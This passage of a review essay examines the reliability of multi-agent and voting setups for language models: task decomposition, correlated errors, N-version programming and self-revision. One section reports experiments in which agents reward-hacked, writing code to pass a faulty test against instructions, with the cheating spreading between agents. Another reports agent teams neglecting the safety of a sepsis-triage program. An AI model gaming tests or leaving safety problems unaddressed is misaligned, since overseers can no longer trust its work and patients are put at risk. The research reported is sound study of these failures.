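Even with isolated steps and voting, OpenAI's o4-mini never solved the puzzle at n = 13. It rarely erred on most steps, but on a few it could be wrong more than half the time. When it failed, it had usually chosen a correct move but then copied the board incorrectly, dropping one R from a long row of identical Rs. GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra B. When the researchers sampled one of o4-mini's hardest steps 50 times, its replies fell into two groups, of 34 and 16. The mistaken votes all supported the same wrong board, whereas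 on MAKER's step 10,241 they had been divided.

An average error rate can hide this problem. Suppose a model always gets 194 of 195 steps right but is right only 40% of the time on the last one. Its average accuracy per step is 99.7%. If every step had that accuracy, voting with k = 3 would fail to complete the task only about six times in a million. With the one hard step, it would fail 77% of the time, because the odds that voting picks the right answer on that step are (0.4/0.6)³, or about 0.3 to 1. Requiring a lead of ten votes would raise the failure rate to more than 98%. On such a step the model behaves like System A, making the same mistake on most runs.

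Isolated steps also can't recover from a mistake. Once a wrong board wins the vote, the next call receives it as the true position, with no earlier boards to compare it with. An agent that kept its history might notice a checker had disappeared, but it would also be exposed to its own earlier mistakes.

This weakness may have simpler fixes. MAKER's format check rejected any position that didn't contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. A similar count of the checkers would reject boards with a missing R or an extra B, so the correct boards would win the vote. Pushkin and Abbe used MAKER's voting rule in their comparison but don't describe a check like this. They suggest numbering the checkers so that the model no longer has to copy long rows of identical letters, but they leave testing this to later work. Their result is still important because most work has no equally simple count to catch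 the mistakes a model makes most often.

### Looking a few steps ahead

In Pushkin and Abbe's remedy, also called LEAD, a program first prompts the model for the next step eight times. If all eight replies agree, the program accepts their answer. Otherwise it prompts the model to predict eight steps ahead from the current position and from each of the positions just before it (two for o4-mini, three for GPT-5.2). Each prediction that covers the disputed step counts as a vote on it, and the program keeps collecting votes until one answer leads by three.

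Predicting further ahead helps because a wrong board may lead to contradictions a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to correct itself. Starting earlier helps because the model approaches the difficult position from a different direction. On GPT-5.2's hardest step at n = 15, predictions were right 50% of the time when they started at that step, 74% when they started one step earlier, and 100% when they started two or three steps earlier. The average across the four starting points is 81%, which is high enough for voting to work.

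The table shows how often each method solved the whole puzzle. Qwen3 is a large open model from Alibaba.

| Model | Size (n) | Moves | Isolated steps with voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
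| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3 | 14 | 224 | 100% | 84% |
| Qwen3 | 15 | 255 | 94% | 96% |
| Qwen3 | 16 | 288 | 0% | 60% |

*The March 2026 version of the paper gave LEAD 52% and 80% for o4-mini at n = 12 and 13, and 87% for GPT-5.2 at n = 15.*

With voting, GPT-5.2 always solved the 224-move puzzle, never solved the 255-move one, and solved the 288-move one 96% of the time. This is strange if errors simply compound with length, but a few hard steps that appear at some sizes and not at others would explain it. Anyone who had tested only the 224-move and 288-move puzzles (n = 14 and n = 16) would have thought the system almost perfectly reliable.

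LEAD did better than voting alone in every case where voting had failed completely, but worse for Qwen3 at n = 14. Looking ahead is harder for the model, and it slightly lowered o4-mini's average accuracy per step even though it helped on the hardest steps. The researchers also changed the first round of voting for GPT-5.2 at n = 17 and Qwen3 at n = 16, so those two scores don't come from the same fixed method as the rest.

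LEAD can also miss errors, because it looks ahead only when the first eight replies disagree. If the model is right 40% of the time on a step, all eight replies will be wrong less than 2% of the time. If it is right only 5% of the time, they will all be wrong 66% of the time, and if they all make the same mistake, LEAD will accept it. The hard steps differed between models, so using several models might help if their mistakes are different enough.

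### What gets lost between agents

In both puzzles, the board contains all the information required for the next call. Most work isn't like this. An agent that has read 50 documents has to summarise them for the next agent, and the summary may leave out something important.

In *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, Rong He (2026) estimated how much such systems lose. The paper's model is a tree in which agents at the bottom collect findings, agents above them write summaries, and one agent at the top writes the final answer. In the simplest version, which has a single tier, one agent reads all the findings itself.

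The main estimate comes from records of 600 research sessions. In 550 cases a search returned exactly one result, and the agent mentioned that result in its next message 57.1% of the time. The paper uses this figure as the share of findings kept in each summary. Each added tier also requires one agent to brief another, and records of other multi-agent systems suggest that about one brief in 16 goes wrong. After both losses, a two-tier system keeps an estimated 53.6% of the findings that a single agent would keep, and a three-tier system keeps 28.7%.

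In He's model, smaller workloads don't make up for this. Agents do overlook more when they have more to read. An agent that found four times as many sources carried forward only about 2.3 times as many. But suppose a system has 10,000 findings and splits the work so that no agent handles more than 100 items. Each finding then goes through two summaries of 100 items instead of one of 10,000. The model's penalty for crowding follows a power law, so the two smaller penalties multiply to exactly the same total as the single large one, and the extra tier still adds its own loss.

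Splitting a task can protect the context of the top agent, which has to last for the whole job. A false finding in a lower agent's context may disappear when that agent finishes, but one in the top agent's context stays there. With two tiers, the top agent reads about √N summaries instead of N findings. The table gives an example with 100 findings, assuming each item the top agent reads has a 2% chance of being wrong.

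| Tiers | Findings kept, compared with one tier | Items the top agent reads | Chance that none is wrong | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100 | 13% | 0.13 |
| 2 | 54% | 10 | 82% | 0.44 |
| 3 | 29% | about 5 | 91% | 0.26 |

Two tiers work best for maximising the product of findings kept and freedom from error. The best number of tiers rises very slowly with the size of the task and is two or three in realistic conditions.

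The argument that tiers lose information is convincing, but the 57.1% figure is a poor guide to how much they lose. It measures how often an agent mentioned a search result in its next message, and an agent has good reason not to mention a useless result. He acknowledges this, and also that a subagent's report differs in kind from a search result. The argument that tiers protect against errors is even weaker, because it assumes that a summary of ten findings is no more likely to contain an error than a single finding, and it counts one false item as total failure. A system that has to find every relevant document should probably avoid extra tiers, but a company can't use the table to decide how many tiers to use.

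### How finely to split

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* calls the best size for a subtask an open question. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, offer a simple way to think about it. Suppose that each earlier step in an agent's context raises its chance of failing on the next step by a, and that each handoff to a new agent adds a risk of h. If each agent handles m steps, it has about m/2 earlier steps in its context on average. The risk per step is then about am/2 from long contexts plus h/m from handoffs. The total is smallest when:

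m = √(2h/a)

In one illustrative example, agents check a ledger. Each transaction an agent has already checked adds 0.2 percentage points to the risk of error, and each handoff to another agent adds about two points. The best number of transactions per agent is √20, or between four and five. If handoffs were four times as risky, it would be about nine.

This helps explain why researchers disagree about splitting. If a long context doesn't make a model less accurate, a is zero and a single agent does at least as well as any team that passes summaries. Anchan and Sen say that several theoretical arguments against splitting make this assumption. MAKER is close to the opposite extreme because handing over a complete board loses almost no information, so one step per call makes sense.

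The two researchers also tested their model's predictions on a real ledger task. They measured how quickly errors rose as the context grew and how much handoffs lowered the success rate, then predicted that a chain of agents handling five steps each would start to outperform a single agent at about ten steps. The chain beat the single agent at 20, 50 and 100 steps, and its success rate was always within nine percentage points of the prediction. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one AI model and one task, and they didn't run it at fewer than 20 steps, where the single agent might have won.

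Splitting a task can also make performance much worse. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites an experiment on PlanCraft, a planning test whose steps must happen in a strict order. Every way of dividing the work among agents lowered performance, by between 39% and 70%. The strict order can't be the whole reason, since Towers of Hanoi has it too. The paper attributes the drop to needless coordination between agents, which MAKER avoids by passing on only the position.

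Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, varied only how finely the task was split. Working out the value-added tax on a sale, often a cross-border one, involved five decisions: what kind of goods or services were being sold, which country's rules applied, what the rate was, whether an exemption applied, and whether the customer had to account for the tax instead of the supplier. Santos divided these decisions among one, two, three or five worker agents, using the same model, tools and coordinating program each time. Each arrangement handled 40 invented cases five times.

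In a separate test, Santos replaced one decision in each case with a wrong one that was correctly formatted and cited a plausible rule.

| Workers | Accuracy | Accuracy with a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 40.5% |
| 2 | 83% | 34.5% |
| 3 | 83% | 34.5% |
| 5 | 77% | 31% |

Two or three workers did best in the ordinary test, but the evidence for this is weak. None of the four main comparisons Santos planned in advance was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. A single agent with no coordinating program scored 75.5%, and a longer prompt with worked examples raised this only to 76.5%. Santos estimates that a study would need about 90 cases to confirm differences of the size seen here.

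With one worker, 23 of the 56 wrong results first went wrong at the choice of country, while with two workers, none did. With five workers, 39 of the 46 wrong results first went wrong at the last decision, where one worker had to combine four records that it hadn't produced. Splitting the task removed one kind of error and added another, so where a task is divided may matter more than how many pieces it is divided into.

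The planted error lowered the single worker's score by 31.5 percentage points and the divided systems' scores by 46 to 48.5. Later workers treated a record that had passed the format checks as true and built on it. The coordinated systems replaced the planted record in about 78% of cases but usually still reached a wrong result. This is evidence against He's model's assumption that an error in a lower agent's context disappears with that agent. It also shows that discarding badly formatted replies doesn't catch every error, since a confident mistake can be correctly formatted.

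Santos got the highest score without splitting the task. When the coordinating program forced the single worker to start again after a simulated failure, the worker's accuracy rose from 72% to 88%, and it used almost three times as many tokens. Santos hadn't planned to test this effect, so the experiment needs repeating, but the result suggests comparing any split with letting one agent try again.

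### Which tasks suit this route

Splitting a task into very small steps suits long procedures that people already know how to write down, where a short record contains everything the next step needs. Updating a large ledger from invoices in many formats could be one example. A model is useful for reading the invoices, and each step needs only the current balances and the next invoice. Ordinary code should do the arithmetic, just as it could have solved Towers of Hanoi.

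Splitting a task into small steps suits open-ended work much less well. Someone starting a company or looking for the cause of an unfamiliar fault can't list the steps beforehand, and an early detail may turn out to matter much later. Meyerson and colleagues consider it a central question whether some important problems can't feasibly be broken into small enough steps. A mixed approach may work for some of these jobs, with a person or a stronger model planning the work and calls to a model doing the routine parts in small steps.

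Even for a suitable task, testing a sample of steps may not reveal the hard ones. Suppose that on one step in 100,000, the model gives the right answer half the time and the same wrong answer the other half. A test of 10,000 steps would have about a 90% chance of including no such step. A million-step job would contain about ten of these steps, and voting would get all ten right only about once in 1,000 attempts.

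The length of the vote gives some warning. With k = 3, a step like this takes nine replies on average, compared with about three for an easy step, so the program could stop when a vote runs long and ask a person to decide. But if the model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, the vote will also finish after three or four replies, and the step will look easy.

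## Experiments on whether copies of a model make the same mistakes

Voting can't correct a mistake that most copies of a model make together. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures from 1952 that were published in 1956, von Neumann asked how to build a dependable machine from parts that sometimes fail. According to Leverentz and Thomas (2018) in *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms*, his answer was that enough redundancy can drive the probability of error towards zero.

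Suppose three copies of a circuit send their outputs to a gate that takes a majority vote. If each copy is wrong with probability q, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability 3q² − 2q³. The gate may also fail, with probability ε, so the final output is wrong with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)(3q² − 2q³). With q at 10% and ε at 1%, this is about 3.7%. More rounds of voting can't reduce this below 1%, because the last gate can always fail. Von Neumann avoided this limit by replacing each wire with a bundle of wires and reading the signal from a large majority of the bundle, so that no single gate decided the result.

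AI developers have an easier problem than von Neumann did in one respect, because an ordinary program counts the votes, as in MAKER, and it hardly ever miscounts. But von Neumann also assumed that the parts failed independently, and copies of a model may not.

The table shows how much this matters for voters who are each wrong 10% of the time. In the middle row, all the voters are wrong together on 5% of questions and make the rest of their mistakes independently.

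| Errors | One voter | Three voters | Nine voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 2.8% | 0.09% |
| Half shared by everyone | 10% | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| All shared by everyone | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Voting can even do harm. If exactly two of the three voters make every mistake together, the majority is wrong 15% of the time.

### Programs written separately

In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority output. Engineers hoped the versions would fail independently. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310.

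In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from the same specification and agreed not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same faults from every program. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more random cases and compared the outputs with those of a well-tested reference program.

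Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed at once on two of those cases. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) estimates that independent failures would have produced about 127 cases in which two or more programs failed together. Knight and Leveson rejected independence with a test statistic of 100.5, well above the 2.33 needed for 99% confidence.

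About half the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one student forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. These mistakes came from gaps in the students' mathematics, and all the shared faults the researchers analysed appeared at both universities. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of describing it inaccurately. The original paper's conclusion was limited to one small program. It showed that calculations that assume programs fail independently overstate reliability, but voting could still be useful.

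Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. They used the original specification with 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million cases, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. That comparison understates the problem, because one very bad program raises the expected number. The 17 programs written in Rust had 419 shared failures, compared with about five expected. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the agent or the language often made no difference to this mistake.

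Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million cases from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Ron and colleagues call this strong evidence for the method, but more than half of the single-program failures came from that one bad program, which the other two members of a group can usually outvote. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. The groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures, so voting had done little for them. Voting protects well against one unusually bad program but poorly against a misunderstanding that most programmers share.

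### How often language models err together

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. On a larger leaderboard, with 349 models and more answer options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

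Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from errors in the answer key. If the key is wrong on a question, good models will all give the right answer and all be marked wrong. The measure also leaves out how often two models are wrong on the same question, which matters just as much for voting.

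Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured that directly. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli compared their judgements with the majority view of 100 people. If the average correlation between the errors of k judges is φ, their votes contain about as much information as this many independent ones:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 (1/0.39). All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the panel was right 77.7% of the time and its best member 84.2%. Kohli deliberately included many sentences that people disagree about, so some of the shared "errors"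 may be consistent readings of ambiguous sentences. The panel would probably do better on questions with clearer answers.

For copies of a single model, the results are much worse. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models, which had to approve or reject factual claims, solutions to maths problems, computer programs and answers to trick questions. The researchers treated each model as if it gave every item a hidden score and approved the item when the score passed a cut-off. They then estimated the correlation between the hidden scores of different voters. (This number is usually higher than the correlation between the errors themselves, so it isn't comparable with Kohli's 0.39.)

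When the same model voted repeatedly with random sampling turned on, the median correlation was 1.00. Taking the majority of three such votes achieved almost nothing. The correlation was about 0.6 between models from different families, which is much better but still limits what voting can do. If every voter is right with probability p and the hidden scores have correlation ρ, the error rate of an unlimited number of voters is:

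Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p at 90% and ρ at 0.6, this comes to about 4.9%, so an infinite committee would only halve a single member's error rate.

The apparent conflict between these results and MAKER's million correct steps comes from the kind of mistake involved. MAKER's model made mostly random mistakes, whereas a model that has learned a popular misconception will usually repeat it. LEAD's hard steps show that a model can also repeat the same mistake in a procedural task.

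### When unanimity is weaker evidence

Li and Hai also allowed the correlation to differ between good and bad items. A unanimous vote can then be weaker evidence that an item is good than a split vote. Suppose five models review answers, and each independently approves a good answer with probability 80%. All five approve one bad answer in ten, and each independently approves any other bad answer with probability 15%. Unanimous approval is then only about three times as likely for a good answer as for a bad one. A four-to-one vote for approval is about 200 times as likely, because the dissenting vote rules out the bad answers that all five always approve.

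The numbers in this example are extreme, but it illustrates why a committee shouldn't automatically use a simple majority or treat unanimity as proof. How many approvals to require also depends on which kind of mistake is worse. Li and Hai estimated each model's tendencies on half the items and chose voting rules for the other half. Choosing the rule based on how bad each kind of mistake is, while assuming the models err independently, reduced the average loss from 60.3 to 52.5 on their scale. Accounting for the measured correlations as well reduced it to 50.8. Most of the improvement therefore came from considering how bad each mistake is, which is much easier than measuring how 28 models' errors depend on each other.

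### How far mixing models helps

The fall in correlation from about 1 to 0.6 suggests that using different models should help, but the weaknesses of individual models still affect a committee's answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the vote did not reliably select the correct answer.

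*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) gives a precise limit on how accurate a combination of models can be. A vote, or a program that chooses which model to use, can only return an answer that some model gave. If β is the fraction of questions that every model gets wrong, the combined system's accuracy can't exceed 1 − β. Correlations between pairs of models aren't enough to calculate β, because two groups of three or more models can have the same pairwise correlations but differ in how often all their models fail at once.

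Chen measured β on several tests. All 67 models tested on 330 maths problems failed the same 17, or 5.2%. At least one of 52 models correctly answered each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, perhaps because with so many models one is likely to guess correctly. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 of these questions, every model failed the same ten. The counts are small, and a program graded the maths by matching answers, so some of the 17 may be grading errors. Even so, multiple-choice tests may lead a developer to greatly overestimate how well a committee of models will handle open-ended work.

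Adding more models usually made the answers less accurate. Chen tried all 455 groups of three from a pool of 15 models, and on hard questions a majority vote was on average ten percentage points less accurate than the group's best member, because weaker models outvoted the strong one. When Chen chose models of similar accuracy, a vote among three different models was on average 2.7 points more accurate than a vote among three answers from the best one. On a maths test where the models' errors were more strongly correlated, the advantage was smaller and not statistically significant.

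Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, help explain why the gain is so small. Two models that are wrong with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and whose errors have correlation ρ, both accept a false claim with probability:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Measurements of the models' internal activity gave a correlation between errors (ρ) of 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. If both models in a pair are wrong 10% of the time, that difference lowers the chance that both are wrong at once from 4.2% to 3.3%. With pairs from different families, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9% by one method and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% by another. Replacing one model with a more accurate one would often help more than replacing it with one that differs more from the other model.

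Mixing models is therefore worth trying when several are about equally good at the task. A company can check cheaply whether mixing could help by giving each model the same few hundred questions from its own work and counting how often they all fail. If they all fail on 5% of the questions, no method of choosing among their answers can reach 99% accuracy.

### Networks of agents that check each other

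*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) analyses systems in which the agents don't all answer the same question. Some agents each judge one small claim, and others check whether groups of claims fit together. The paper uses mathematics from error-correcting codes, which let a receiver reconstruct lost parts of a message from the parts that arrive.

In one example, a four-step proof has a mistake in the third step, and the agents judging steps 3 and 4 give no answer. If a check on steps 2 and 4 together passes, both steps are right. If a check on steps 1, 2 and 3 together fails, and steps 1 and 2 are known to be right, the mistake must be in step 3. The network can therefore fill in both missing answers without asking either agent again.

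The theory allows for an agent that gives no answer, a check that produces no result and a message that gets lost. It predicts what fraction of claims a large random network will leave unresolved and shows that each kind of failure needs a different fix. It also identifies small clusters of claims that stay unresolved however long the agents exchange messages, because each claim depends on another in the cluster. Adding checks that link the cluster to the rest of the network can allow these claims to be resolved.

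All of this assumes that the checks are sound, meaning that a check may fail to answer but never approves something false. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik state that their theory doesn't cover confident mistakes or correlated failures. The assumption suits a program that checks formal proofs much better than it suits a language model reviewing another model's work. If a check approves even one false claim, the error could spread to every claim that depends on it, as the planted errors did in Santos's tax experiment.

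### Agents that copy each other

Errors can also become correlated while agents work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code to pass the faulty test anyway. In most of the 17 experiments, all the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

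| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task, working alone | 7% |
| A statement that code passing the tests is accepted | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed its acceptance | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly all such cheats | 34% |

*The rates come from separate experiments.*

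If three agents each cheat 7% of the time independently, a majority of them cheat, and the vote fails, about 1.4% of the time. Letting agents running the same model read a shared record raises each agent's rate to 94%, and the same voting rule then fails about 99% of the time.

Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' work, and planted one cheat. After three more rounds, the share of cheats had risen from 11% to 30%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. The experiments that changed only the label on a cheat are better evidence of cause and effect, because neighbours may have other things in common.

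Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. When one cheat was visible but nobody had marked it as accepted, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did with one warning, and 2 did with two warnings. In another experiment, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning when the system had already accepted the cheat. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests.

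The effect isn't universal, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The cheating also mostly didn't carry over when a new agent took up a second problem with only the first agent's notes. And every task was impossible to complete honestly, which is unusual in ordinary work. Still, the results show that testing one agent alone can give a badly wrong estimate of how a team of identical agents will behave.

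### Agents that leave problems to each other

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found a different way that adding agents can fail to add protection. They asked either one agent or a team to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Each team had a manager, who divided up the work, and eight coders. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model.

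With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and five or less for two other models. Since the goals conflicted, the teams were partly choosing to give more weight to cost and less to safety. But they were also less likely to test the finished program as a whole, and less likely to try to fix it when they noticed that it was missing sick patients. These behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the average gap. Coders kept to their own modules, so a problem with the whole program could be nobody's job, which social scientists call diffusion of responsibility.

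Adding a group chat didn't reliably help, and neither did giving each coder a reviewer, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one coder who was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any file. It brought the teams' results on the sepsis task back within the single agent's range. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, the same remedy worked for most models but closed only part of the gap for Opus 4.6. Diffusion of responsibility also explained less of the gap there, so putting one coder in charge of safety may not be enough for every kind of work.

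## Experiments on checking and revising answers

Even a mistake that every copy of a model makes can be corrected if a reviewer notices it. In the simplest arrangement, the model reviews its own answer and writes a new one, perhaps several times. (Some tiny networks do something similar internally, refining an answer before they give it.) But the model may also change answers that were right.

### A model of repeated revision

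Suppose each round of revision repairs a wrong answer with probability r and spoils a right one with probability d. If a share A of the answers is right before a round, the share that is right afterwards is:

A(1 − d) + (1 − A)r

If each round repairs a share r of the wrong answers and spoils a share d of the right ones, accuracy settles at r/(r + d), where repairs balance losses, as in Miranda's model of an agent that goes off track and recovers. Each round multiplies the gap between accuracy and that limit by 1 − r − d. The table uses a starting accuracy of 80% and r = 0.2.

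| Right answers spoiled per round (d) | After 1 round | After 2 | After 5 | After 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 73% | 69% | 67% | 67% |
| 1% | 83% | 86% | 91% | 94% | 95% |
| None | 84% | 87% | 93% | 98% | 100% |

The starting accuracy does not affect the limit. A reviewer that lowers an 80% accurate system to 67% would raise a 50% accurate system to 67%, so revision is most likely to harm the systems that are already most accurate. High reliability also requires the model to spoil very few right answers. To settle at 99.9% with r at 0.2, it can spoil only about one in 5,000 per round.

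Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived this formula and tested it on eight models and eight sets of questions. They measured the two rates in one round and used them to predict accuracy over five, and the predictions closely matched the results. When they gave the models a perfect verifier, which stops right answers from being changed, accuracy climbed towards 100%. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkovScale*, apply the same formula to each question separately. Their system estimates the model's chance of being right on the first attempt and skips revision if that chance is already above the limit.

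An average repair rate can still mislead when some mistakes are much harder to repair than others. Suppose the model repairs 40% of one half of its wrong answers each round and can never repair the other half. The first round would repair 20% of all wrong answers, as in the table, but even with no spoiling, accuracy would level off at 90% instead of approaching 100%. System A's ten failures would remain after every round if A did not detect them as errors.

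### The dispute of 2023

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) reported that language models could improve their own work without outside help. The same model wrote an answer, criticised it and revised it, for up to four rounds. When GPT-4's original and revised dialogue replies were compared, the revised reply was preferred about 75% of the time. GPT-4's score for writing a sentence that included 20 to 30 given concepts rose from 15% to 45%.

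On school maths problems, however, GPT-4's accuracy rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%, and GPT-3.5's stayed at 64.1%. The researchers said this was because the models couldn't detect whether their answers contained errors. ChatGPT's feedback on its maths was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that some studies reporting gains on reasoning tasks had used the answer key to decide when to stop revising. They ran the same kind of revision with and without the key.

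| Model and test | First answer | Revised, using the key | Revised twice, without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Using the answer key sets d to zero, because the program stops as soon as the answer is right. It also helps a model guess on a multiple-choice test, since ruling out a wrong option leaves fewer to choose from. Without the key, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the common-sense questions fell to 38.1% after one round, so it must have changed at least about half of its right answers to wrong ones. GPT-4 answered only 200 questions on each test, so its two-point fall on the common-sense questions could easily be due to chance.

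Huang and colleagues had two further objections. The first was that a debate between three copies of a model over two rounds, which takes nine responses, got 83.0% of maths problems right, whereas a simple vote among nine responses got 88.2%. The second was that some first attempts had suffered from a poor prompt. When the researchers put the full instructions for the sentence-writing task into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8%, and revising those sentences lowered the score to 75.1%.

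The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, as both found that unaided revision did not help with maths. *Self-Refine*'s big gains came mostly on tasks where people or a model judged which version was better, and a decent reply can nearly always be improved. Huang and colleagues were right about reasoning, at least for the models of 2023, but their only evidence against revision on other kinds of work is the sentence-writing result.

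### When unaided revision helps

Newer models gain more from revision, though the gains depend heavily on the task. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (June 2026), Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues tested five models on six benchmarks without giving them tools, answer keys or outside feedback. One benchmark used SAT problems, in which the model has to set variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. A solution can be very hard to find, but the model can check one simply by going through the conditions. Two others were BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge.

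The researchers counted how many answers went from wrong to right and from right to wrong, which gives r and d directly.

| Model and test | First answer | After revision | Repaired (r) | Spoiled (d) | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 76% | 94% | 74% | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral Large, SAT | 35% | 65% | 50% | 6% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH | 84% | 85% | 25% | 3% | 88% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, BBEH | 39% | 43% | 11% | 8% | 58% |
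| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH | 35% | 34.5% | 20% | 38% | 34% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Humanity's Last Exam | 11% | 13.5% | 12% | 77% | 14% |

*BBEH figures are for multiple-choice questions. The limits assume that later rounds would go like the first.*

Claude Haiku 4.5 was excellent at reviewing its SAT answers but poor at reviewing its BBEH answers. On BBEH it started almost exactly at its limit, so revision changed a quarter of its results from right to wrong or from wrong to right without changing its total score. On Humanity's Last Exam its score rose even though it changed three-quarters of its right answers to wrong ones. It had so few right answers to lose that something close to guessing again was enough to raise the score. A user who saw only the higher accuracy would think the model had found its mistakes.

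Stav and colleagues also had two other models rate how easy it was to check answers to each BBEH task. Revision tended to help more on tasks whose answers were easier to check, with a correlation of 0.65, and gains were close to zero or negative on tasks such as recommending films. These results support using revision where the model can test an answer against explicit conditions. But a short program could often do this testing instead, and a program that checks SAT answers makes no mistakes. The study also didn't compare revision with voting using the same amount of compute, so it doesn't answer Huang and colleagues' objection about the compute revision uses.

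*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) separates detecting an error from locating it and fixing it, and reports that weaker models fixed a larger share of their errors than a stronger one did. This may be because a strong model makes few careless mistakes, so the rest tend to be ones it can't recognize. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) tries to make errors easier to locate by having the model reason in separate steps, find the first wrong step and start again from the one before it. When a perfect verifier identified which answers were wrong, this method produced gains of 15% to 31%.

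A model may fail to fix an error even when told exactly what is wrong. *CCTU* (2026) tested how well models use tools under complicated restrictions, and gave them detailed feedback on each error. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65% of its errors, no other model reached 60%, and OpenAI's o3 corrected 19%. More reasoning helped some models but made others worse, apparently because it led them further into a wrong approach.

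### Errors inside teams of agents

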